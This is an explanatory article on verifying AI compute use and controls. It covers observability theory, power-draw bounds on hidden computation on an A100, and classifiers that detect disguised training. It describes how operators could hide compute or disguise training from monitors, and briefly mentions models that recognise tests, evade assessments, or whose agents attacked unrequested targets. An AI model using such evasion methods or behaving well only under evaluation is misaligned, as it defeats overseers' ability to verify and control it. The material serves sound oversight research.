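# Monitoring AI compute, controls and objectives that cannot be observed directly: redundant sensors, proxies and common-mode failure

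## What cannot be read directly in an AI system

An overseer monitoring an AI system while people build or use it may want to know how much computation its chips perform, whether the limits on the system are working, or what goals it picked up in training. No instrument measures any of these directly. The overseer has to infer them from evidence such as electricity use, log files or the system's answers in tests, and usually combines several sources in case one is wrong. Combining them helps only if they do not all go wrong together. This problem is much older than AI, and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island illustrates most of it.

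### The Three Mile Island accident

Around 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the main pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes before the staff shut a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

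The control room had a light for this valve, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had moved. This kind of reading is a *command signal*. It records an instruction and looks the same whether or not the instruction was carried out. The light had been added as a remedy after the same valve stuck open in an incident a year before the accident.

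The staff also had to judge how much water was in the reactor. According to an older account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, no instrument showed how much water covered the core. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that a gauge seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff instead took a high water level in the pressurizer, a separate tank connected to the cooling system, to mean that water covered the core.

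The amount of water over the core was a *hidden state*, a fact about a system that matters to its overseer but that no instrument measures directly. The pressurizer level was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a hidden state because the two usually change together.

That morning the water level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor was losing water. With the relief valve stuck open, pressure fell until water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed liquid water into the pressurizer. The staff had learned in training to avoid a completely full pressurizer, because pressure is then hard to control. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, so the staff cut the flow to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the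 staff had not cut the flow.

The mistake can be explained without a faulty gauge, because the pressurizer really was filling up. Its level had tracked the amount of water in the core for as long as the reactor ran normally, but it no longer did. The same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, when a relief valve stuck open. The pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and the staff interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was at only 9 percent power and the backup valve was shut after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated it, but nobody told the utilities how to respond correctly before the Three Mile Island accident.

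The staff at Three Mile Island had other evidence that the valve was open. The temperature of the drain pipe below it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The staff discounted the reading because a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time before the accident. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building, another sign of a leak. *Redundancy* means using more than one sensor for the same fact, so that the overseer can still check it if one sensor fails. The plant had a fair amount of redundancy, but more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

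Several instruments also went off-scale. Nobody had designed them to follow an accident, so the staff lost their readings when they most needed them. This is *common-mode failure* (also common-cause failure), in which several sensors fail together from one shared cause. Here the cause was a design assumption, but it can also be a physical condition. Three more gauges on the pressurizer would have misled the staff just as badly as the first, because steam in the reactor would have pushed up all of their readings. A mistaken belief can have a similar effect. People who are sure that a valve is shut will find a separate innocent explanation for each sign that it is open.

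### Operators, verifiers and their errors

The *operator* is the party that runs the AI system being monitored, such as a company training a model in its own data center. Many papers call it the "prover". The *verifier* is the party that must establish what the system is doing, which could be a regulator, an auditor, a foreign government or a safety team inside the same company.

The operators at Three Mile Island had every reason to want to know what was wrong with their plant, but an AI operator may not want accurate monitoring. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide its violations. This standard is much harder to meet than accuracy in ordinary use, because the operator can choose the conditions under which a proxy stops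 working.

Any monitor makes two kinds of error. Its *miss rate* is the share of real violations that it fails to flag, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 computing jobs, of which 20 break a rule. It flags 15 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 innocent jobs. The miss rate is 5/20, or 25 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5 percent. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 49 of the monitor's 64 flags are mistakes, because innocent jobs are so much more common than violations. A verifier who has to sort through these flags is in a similar position to the control-room staff with their 100 alarms.

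### Compute use

An *AI chip*, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Most of these are *floating-point operations*, single additions or multiplications of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. In *training*, the chips run a model on data and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. In *inference*, they run a trained model to produce answers. *Compute* is the total amount of calculation, often counted in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

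A verifier cannot directly read how much compute an operator has used or what it was for, because calculations leave no lasting mark outside the chip. Chips and their software produce *telemetry*, which is data about their own operation, such as how busy a chip is. But those readings usually pass through machines that the operator controls. A power meter outside the chip does not depend on those machines, but it measures only power, which chips use for both training and inference.

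Full access to the operator's code, data and models would answer many of these questions, but it would also expose the operator's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on methods that keep those secrets confidential. They divide the task in two. The verifier has to check that the *declared* uses of compute are what the operator reports them to be, and it has to rule out *undeclared* uses, both in data centers it knows about and in any it does not.

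A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 GPU-hours available in 30 days. If the operator's log accounts for 670,000 of them, no one can tell from the log alone whether the remaining 50,000, about 7 percent, were idle time or a training run that the operator left out. Even with a perfect count, a rule about the number of operations is useful only if that number is related to the danger. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that verification does not solve.

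### Control state

An AI system's *control state* is whether a limit on it is in force. The limit might be a barrier between a test environment and the internet, a filter on dangerous requests, a restriction on which files the system may change, or a requirement to log its actions.

A verifier can most easily see the setting that somebody chose. A configuration file with network access switched off is a command signal, like the light for the relief valve, and shows only what the system was told to do. The verifier can also try to send a message out of the test environment. If the message fails, that route was closed at that moment, but another route may be open, and someone may change the setting later. An absence of recorded breaches is also weak evidence that a barrier works, because none would be recorded if nothing had pushed against the barrier or if the log was broken.

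Three Mile Island had failures of this kind too. The emergency pumps for the steam generators started within seconds, and a staff member noted that they were running. But valves on both pipes they fed were closed, so no water reached the generators for eight minutes. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the staff missed the other. The plant's charcoal filters also caught less radioactive iodine than intended, because earlier improper use had apparently exhausted part of the charcoal. The President's Commission found that the NRC had waived a required test of the filters in one of the buildings. AI systems have already done things their operators did not intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

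### Objectives

A model's *objectives* are what it has learned to pursue. Developers shape them indirectly by rewarding some outputs over others, and training adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. These parameters are a very long list of numbers, none of which is labeled as a goal.

Behavior is easier to observe, but different objectives can produce the same behavior. Suppose one model has learned to help its users and another has learned to get high scores from whoever grades it. As long as graders reward helpful answers, the two will respond identically. They differ only when the highest-scoring answer is not the most helpful one, so the verifier has to find such cases. The verifier also has to account for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Asking the model about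 its goals has the same problem, because its answers are also behavior.

The alternative is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a summary of his proposals, describes current methods as limited and adds that powerful models may evade assessments. A verifier checking compute mainly has to worry about deception by the operator, but when the model's objectives are in question, the operator may know no more than anyone else, and the misleading evidence may come from the model.

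### Verifiable pacing in late 2026

These problems became practical in 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies began asking for ways to control the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, warns that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. One version carries 1,171 signatures from company employees; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives a slightly higher count. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the companies for a pacing framework that is "independently verifiable by third parties", though the July statement does not mention verification by name. Also in September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with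 access like that of employees, which he called the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. By the end of November, such evaluators had started work at Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI then proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies can admit human evaluators now, but much of the equipment for checking such commitments is not ready. In a 2025 paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues outlined six largely independent layers of verification and cautioned that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expected that operators could get around the layers that rely on chips and sensors until research had progressed substantially. More than a year later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,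 proposed that companies log all their compute for audit, but judged the basic version of this scheme too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even when companies are trying to cheat.

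## Observability: when measurements determine the hidden state

An overseer can calculate some hidden states exactly from the right measurements, but for others the available sensors never supply enough information, however long they run. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, a system is *observable* if measurements over some finite period determine its hidden state uniquely, and there is a precise test for this property. The engineering society IEEE dates the concept to 1960 and credits it to Rudolf Kalman.

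### Position and velocity

A cart moving along a straight line at constant speed is a simple example. Its *state*, the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future, consists of its position and velocity. If the cart starts 40 meters from a marker and moves away at 3 meters per second, a sensor that reads its position once a second gives 40, 43, 46 and so on. The first reading is the starting position, and the difference between the first two gives the velocity, so two readings are enough to determine the whole state.

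A speedometer on the same cart gives 3, 3, 3. It would give the same readings if the cart had started 400 meters from the marker, or anywhere else. Someone could add up the distance traveled to find the cart's position only if they already knew where it started.

Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines observability for individual quantities that depend linearly on the state, such as position, velocity or a weighted sum of the two. A quantity is observable if a finite run of measurements fixes its exact value, whatever the state is. The system is "completely observable" if every such quantity is observable. If the cart has only a speedometer, its velocity is observable but its position is not, so whether a sensor is adequate depends on which quantity the overseer wants to know.

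### The rank condition

In larger systems it is harder to see by inspection whether the measurements are sufficient. The general test starts by writing each reading in terms of the unknowns. If the cart's starting position is p and its velocity is v, the position sensor reads p at first and p + v one second later. The speedometer reads v both times. The coefficients of p and v, with one row for each reading, form the *observability matrix*:

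```
              position sensor     speedometer
                  p   v              p   v
first reading   [ 1   0 ]          [ 0   1 ]
second reading  [ 1   1 ]          [ 0   1 ]
```

The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The position sensor's matrix has rank 2, which equals the number of unknowns. The speedometer's matrix has two identical rows, so its rank is 1. According to Lall's *Observability and state estimation*, a system with n unknowns is observable exactly when its observability matrix has rank n. If the state changes from x to Ax at each step and the sensors read Cx, this matrix consists of the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹.

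The matrix can stop there because later readings add no information about the state. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese state the theorem in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*: a state hidden over n steps stays hidden over any number of steps. The cart has two unknowns, so two million speedometer readings give no more information about its position than two.

A system can be observable with fewer sensors than unknowns. Yadav's *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design* works through the position and velocity example in continuous time, including a case where a single sensor reads the sum of the two. The observability matrix again has rank 2. For the cart, this sensor would read 43 and then 46. The difference between the readings gives a velocity of 3, and subtracting that from the first reading gives a starting position of 40.

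The timing of readings can also matter. Dahleh and colleagues describe a particle that oscillates like a weight on a spring, with a sensor that reads only its position. These readings normally determine its velocity too. But if they come exactly half a cycle apart, the position just changes sign each time, however fast the particle is moving, so the velocity is unobservable even though the sensor works perfectly.

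Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable (inputs can steer its state). Someone who has only the inputs and outputs cannot reconstruct the rest.

### What a duplicate sensor adds

Suppose the overseer installs a second speedometer on the cart. The observability matrix now has four rows, two from each meter, and all four are (0, 1). The rank is still 1, so the measurements still don't determine the cart's position.

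The second speedometer does provide redundancy for the velocity reading, and it improves accuracy if the two speedometers have independent random errors. In Lall's formula for this improvement, each reading adds to a matrix that measures how much is known about the state. After t readings from one speedometer, the entry for velocity is t and the entry for position is 0. With two speedometers, the velocity entry is 2t, which halves the variance of the velocity error, but the position entry is still 0. Lall concludes that "no signal processing of any kind" can recover the state of an unobservable system.

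A sensor that measures something different can raise the rank. In another of Lall's examples, four sensors track a particle moving in a plane, each measuring distance along a different direction. One sensor alone shows only the motion along its own direction. Adding any second sensor at a different angle makes the position and velocity fully observable, and the remaining two reduce the effect of noise. Hogg (2025) points out in *Advanced Control Systems* that each additional measurement costs money, so it is worth checking the rank before buying another sensor of the same kind.

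### Power and computation

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows how the readings depend on the state. With an AI chip, the operator controls part of that relationship. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint, examine how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from a verifier who has a power meter outside the chip. They model the chip's power as

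power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power that goes to electrical leakage, cooling and idle circuits instead of computation. The authors measure energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. One trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each use one watt.

The meter's single reading depends on three unknowns, which are overhead power, operations per second and energy per operation. Suppose a chip draws 280 watts, of which 80 are overhead. It could be performing 100 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each, or 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. The power reading is the same in both cases, although the chip does twice as much computation in the second.

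Differences of this size are realistic because most of the energy goes into switching transistors, and the operator can change how many of them switch. Kimpson and colleagues tested 60 combinations of settings on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip. The number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them, changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The data being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88. Multiplying zeros flips very few bits, while the test data that used the most energy alternated between opposite bit patterns, so every bit flipped each time. Reading the data from more distant memory added only about 4 percent, although the researchers expect a larger effect for jobs that spend more of their time moving data. Across all the combinations, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules.

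### The identified set

Measurements that do not determine a hidden state can still narrow it down. The *identified set* contains every hidden state consistent with the measurements. For the cart with a speedometer, it contains every possible position combined with a velocity of 3 meters per second. For the chip, each member is a possible explanation of the power trace that specifies the rate of computation, energy per operation and overhead at every moment. Adding up the operations in each explanation gives a range of possible totals, and the verifier cannot tell from the meter where in this range the true total lies.

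Measuring for longer does not solve the problem. It averages out random errors in the meter, but the perfect meter assumed in the analysis has none. Over a window ten times as long, an operator can hide ten times as many operations, so the hidden share of the machine's capacity stays the same. A second power meter on the same cable would guard against a broken meter but leave the range of possible totals unchanged.

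To turn this range into a measure of hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot forge the meter's readings and that it ran all the work it declared. The smallest possible total is then the declared amount, and anything above it is undeclared. The *hidden-compute bound* is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the measurement cannot exclude, divided by the machine's capacity. The authors define capacity as the number of operations the machine could perform in the window at full speed in the declared number format. Hidden work may use a faster format, so the bound can be greater than one.

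### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The operator can do only as much hidden work as the chip has time for, and must keep the total energy low enough to look honest.

Suppose the operator declares D operations in a window of T seconds. The verifier has confirmed their number format but does not know how much energy their data required, so honest work could have used anywhere from L to H joules per operation. The overhead could vary by up to W watts. The verifier has to accept any energy total that an honest operator could have reached, up to D operations at H joules each plus the highest overhead. Hidden work can only add energy, so only a total above this ceiling is suspicious.

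An operator who wants to hide work makes everything else as cheap as possible. Running the declared work at L instead of H saves (H − L) × D, and keeping the overhead at the bottom of its band saves W × T. The operator can spend these savings on hidden operations. If each of them costs at least m,

hidden operations ≤ ((H − L) × D + W × T) / m

The machine's capacity is F × T, where F is its peak speed in the declared format. Dividing both sides by this capacity, and writing h for the share of it that the declared work uses, gives

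energy limit = h × (H − L) / m + W / (m × F)

The declared work takes up at least a share h of the window, which leaves at most 1 − h for hidden work. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one,

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

The hidden-compute bound is the smaller of these two limits. As h rises, the energy limit rises because more declared work provides more cover, while the capacity limit falls because less time is free. The operator chooses h, so the verifier has to plan for the point where the two limits cross.

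### The bound on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured most of these quantities with large matrix multiplications, because they could calculate the exact number of operations from the matrix sizes. Declared work in fp16, a 16-bit format, used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation.

To find the overhead, they recorded the chip's power in five idle conditions. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, from a cold chip, and the highest was 96.2 watts, immediately after heavy work. Allowing for a 5 percent meter error in each direction widened the range to 41.2 watts.

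The authors measured the energy used by hidden work in a separate experiment. They ran a fixed amount of declared work at the start of a ten-second window, added a varying number of hidden multiplications, and left the chip idle for the rest. The hidden multiplications used zeros in int8, an 8-bit integer format that uses the least energy of any the chip offers. Total energy rose almost linearly, by 0.53 pJ per added operation, with a statistical lower limit of 0.51 pJ. This is the extra energy that an operation uses on a chip that is already switched on. Dividing total energy by the total number of operations would have given a figure at least 0.26 pJ higher, because it would have attributed idle power to the hidden work, and the verifier would have underestimated how much work an operator could hide.

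The A100's published peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2. With these values,

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

| Declared utilization (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden-compute bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
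| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The worst case is a bound of 1.16 at 42 percent utilization. In a ten-second window, the operator would declare about 1.31 quadrillion operations, and an honest run could use up to 3,880 joules on them, including overhead. An operator who minimized the energy used by the declared work and overhead would need only 2,040 joules, leaving 1,840. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough energy for about 3.6 quadrillion hidden operations, which the chip could complete in the remaining 5.8 seconds. A fully loaded machine performs only 3.12 quadrillion fp16 operations in ten seconds, so the meter readings alone cannot rule out a full machine's worth of hidden work.

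The meter still provides some protection. If the operator reports that a chip was idle, the bound is 0.26, so the verifier would notice if the chip had been running at full speed. The figure of 1.16 also relies on published peak speeds, which real programs do not reach. The paper's programs ran at 247 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 308 trillion in int8. At these speeds the bound would be 0.91.

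### A test of the bound

The bound assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as few resources as possible at the same time, which may not be achievable on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built a schedule for hiding work to see how close an operator could get to the bound in practice.

They compared pairs of ten-second runs. The honest run processed a declared fp16 job with data that took more energy to process, then sat idle. The cheating run processed the same number of declared operations with data that took less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden int8 operations. They counted the cheating run as undetected if its energy use stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations. In one comparison, at 10 percent utilization, the two kinds of run averaged 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of 0.9 percent.

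The hidden work that passed this test was 0.19 of the machine's capacity at 10 percent utilization, 0.29 at 15 percent and 0.41 at 21.6 percent. The mathematical bound at 21.6 percent is 0.72, so the schedule reached more than half of it. Above about 24 percent, the cheating run no longer fit into the window at the speeds the authors' programs achieved. Under the authors' assumptions, the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16, so better mathematics alone could not bring the bound below 0.41.

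The operations counted in the 0.41 may not be useful. The hidden operations in this test used 0.54 pJ each, close to the lowest energy the authors measured for multiplying zeros. In a separate experiment, operations in a working piece of a language model used at least 2.53 pJ each. At that rate, the same energy would have supported only about 0.09 of the machine's capacity.

### Lowering the bound

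The bound falls if the verifier can rule out some of the operator's options. The simplest restriction is on the number format of the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator secretly training an advanced model would very likely use a 16-bit format, because training one from scratch in int8 is not practical. An fp16 operation uses at least 0.76 pJ, and the chip runs hidden fp16 work no faster than declared fp16 work. Together, these two limits lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.66.

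The authors also work through a series of stronger conditions, in which each row keeps the ones above it and hidden work may again use int8:

| Added condition | Bound |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model operations that the authors tested | 0.071 |
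| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared job, with its original data, on the verifier's own chips shows how much energy the job should have used. This removes most of the uncertainty about how much energy its data took to process. Some remains because the verifier's hardware differs slightly from the operator's. The bound of 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, which the authors use for chips from different vendors, the bound would be about 0.54. When they repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, the results agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, but they did not test other kinds of chip.

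Re-running the job leaves the bound near 1 unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. Faster clocks need a higher voltage, and the authors estimate that voltage alone can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the operator cannot falsify, the data center could lock the clock at a fixed speed, or an antenna next to the machine could pick up the frequency from its electromagnetic emissions. The authors say that none of these methods is ready for use, so a verifier today cannot reach even 0.34. An antenna would add a different kind of measurement from power, as the missing position sensor would have done for the cart.

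The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operator wants to hide useful computation. The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and do no useful work, so the authors also tested one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, processing real text in int8. In the two configurations they tried, an added operation used 2.54 pJ (lower limit 2.53) and 3.21 pJ. The same spare energy would therefore power only about a fifth as many operations as before. The authors do not claim that all useful computation needs this much energy, and an operator who found a way to do useful work with less could hide more than 0.071.

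The last condition excludes the overhead of a cold chip, since a chip that has worked throughout the window cannot be cold. This narrows the overhead band from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound to 0.059. Uncertainty about the overhead still accounts for about 70 percent of the bound. If the verifier had a trusted direct measurement of the overhead, the bound would fall to 0.030.

### Assumptions and limits

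All of these figures hold only if the operator ran the declared work. If it skipped some of that work, it could use the freed time and energy for hidden computation as well. A power meter cannot detect this, so the verifier needs a separate check that the declared work ran.

The experiments also gave the operator less freedom than the model allows, because the platform did not allow control of the clock speed, which stayed within about 3 percent during the main cost measurements. An operator who could vary it might lower the cost of running declared work and adding hidden work, so 1.16 may be too low for a real adversary. The capacity limit would still keep the bound below 2 for declared fp16 work and hidden int8 work on an A100, however low the cost of the hidden operations.

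The energy readings came from a counter inside the chip. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where nobody is trying to deceive the experimenters, but an outside meter is meant to replace this kind of telemetry. An outside meter would also measure cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the overhead band and raise the bound.

The authors tested only A100s and did not extend their formula to a whole data center. If the result for one chip did carry over, a bound of 0.059 would let the operator of a 1,000-chip data center hide up to the work of 59 chips. But the operator can also choose how to divide declared work among the chips, and the authors do not establish how much more this would let it hide.

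The formula uses only the total energy in each window. A real chip cannot change its power use arbitrarily fast, so the shape of the trace over time might further narrow the range of possible totals. The authors suggest that the trace's rhythm could also help a verifier distinguish training from inference, a task they leave to other methods.

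## Proxies: telling AI training from other work

Kimpson and colleagues calculated a bound on how much undeclared computation an operator could hide, but a verifier may also need to know what kind of computation it was. Some proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but allow inference. Under these agreements, the hidden state is whether a chip is training a model. Four studies from 2026 tested proxies for this state, all using the power or current that chips draw. A verifier could also use other evidence, such as a network tap on the traffic between chips.

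### What makes a good proxy

A good proxy responds strongly to the hidden state and to little else. A monitor will miss real violations if the proxy responds weakly, and will raise false alarms if the proxy also responds to other things. The drain pipe's temperature at Three Mile Island was a poor proxy because a small leak also heated the pipe.

The proxy also has to stay calibrated, meaning the relationship between the reading and the hidden state must be the same in use as in testing. The pressurizer level lost its calibration during the accident.

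Finally, an operator who wants to deceive the verifier should not be able to make the proxy misrepresent the hidden state easily. Meeting this requirement is the main difficulty in monitoring AI compute. How much a disguise burdens the operator matters as much as whether it is possible. If it halves the speed of training, the operator needs twice as many chips or twice as much time, and may decide that cheating is not worthwhile.

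### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training repeats the same step many times. In the *forward pass*, the chips run the model on a batch of data. In the *backward pass*, they calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error in the output. The *optimizer update* then changes the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

In a typical layer of a model, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication and the backward pass takes two (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-PowerTrace*). Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass over it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator can change when the energy for this extra computation is used, but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training.

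Energy use alone does not identify training, because inference on three times as much text could use the same amount. Rahman and Tajdari also tried the ratio of calculations to memory traffic. Of 286 kinds of non-training work they ran on an H100, 101 had a ratio within the range for training. A detector therefore needs to track how the readings change over time.

Large training runs produce a strong pattern in power use because thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80 percent during the pause. It estimates that a job using 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), measurements of real jobs on H100s show swings that repeat at intervals ranging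 from one second to tens of seconds. In the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), computation fills between 55 and 80 percent of each cycle.

Even on a single chip, power dips briefly during the optimizer update, before the next forward pass begins, probably because the speed of the chip's memory limits the update.

A repeating power trace is, on its own, weak evidence of training, because inference can also produce one. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 runs of *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference, taking ten power readings a second. A chip running inference uses more power in *prefill*, when it reads a prompt, than in *decode*, when it writes the answer piece by piece. If a server always handles the same number of requests and their answers have similar lengths, the requests start and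 finish together, and power rises and falls in a regular cycle.

The pulses that training produces in a data center's power use can also disappear for innocent reasons, because large power swings cause problems for the electricity grid. Southern Company, a US utility, limits a facility's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). This range includes the faster training cycles. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smoothed a cluster's power use until the training pulses were gone. If a data center installed such software after a verifier had calibrated its meter, the proxy would stop working even though no one had tried to cheat.

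### Telemetry from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs covered training, inference and non-AI work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Collecting the readings does not slow the chip, and the readings contain nothing about the model or its data.

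The authors then built a classifier called a *random forest*, which combines the answers of many decision trees. On 30-second stretches from runs left out of its examples, it was right 98.2 percent of the time, with a miss rate of 1.1 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent. To test it on new hardware, they left each of nine chip types out of the examples in turn. Its accuracy on undisguised work from the missing type was always at least 99 percent.

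About 30 percent of the runs contained disguised training. The disguises fell into 20 families, developed over five rounds of finding weaknesses in the current classifier and then retraining it. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed one family completely. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had examples of, but a real operator may use one that the verifier has never seen. To measure detection of unfamiliar disguises, each family in turn was left out of the training examples and then used to test the classifier. Detection averaged 95.2 percent for disguises designed without access to the classifier's internal workings, and was 42.6 percent for the hardest family, whose designers had that access.

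Disguises that spread training over several chips did worse, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of them. This is encouraging, since advanced models need many chips, but the largest test used only eight, all in one machine. The paper argues that the remaining disguises would be uneconomic for the largest models, but it leaves the cost of the most successful ones to future work.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. If a customer rents chips from a cloud company, the company controls the software that collects the telemetry and can reasonably trust the readings. An operator that owns the chips could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would then need tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings, so the 98.2 percent figure does not apply to such an operator.

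Measuring from outside also had a small advantage. With several of the disguises, a plug-in power meter on a desktop computer showed that the rest of the machine used 180 to 230 watts on top of the chip's reported power, compared with 68 to 80 watts in ordinary work. The chip's own readings did not include this difference.

### A current probe on one chip

An *off-chip sensor* is physically separate from the AI chip, so a verifier can own it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current about 10 million times a second.

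The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, ten of each workload. The workloads were inference and three forms of training on each of 17 publicly available language models, plus 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on language models that were not in its training data. None of its inputs depended on the absolute size of the current, so an operator could not evade detection simply by reducing the power use of every workload.

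Such fast sampling was mostly unnecessary. Nearly all of the signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and using only one reading in 256 reduced accuracy only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent.

They made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the hardest one. They then added a rule to detect the brief power dip of an optimizer update, which raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. They tuned the rule to add no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it added some on recordings they had not used for tuning.

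The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, an operator would need more than three times as many chip-hours to process the same training data.

The study covers only one chip, and its inference recordings contain only prefill-type work and no decoding, the stage that generates the answer. It therefore does not establish how well the classifier would recognize ordinary use of a language model, which involves both stages.

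### The power use of a whole facility

A verifier may not be able to put a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examine what a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated the power use of one, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own model for inference.

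The detector looks for the repeated cycle of computation and communication. The cycle's frequency varies because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and overheating or network congestion can delay a chip for minutes or hours. The detector divides each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that best follows one strong frequency, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training produces a strong frequency that changes slowly, so its path gets a high score.

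With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, even when the frequency drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

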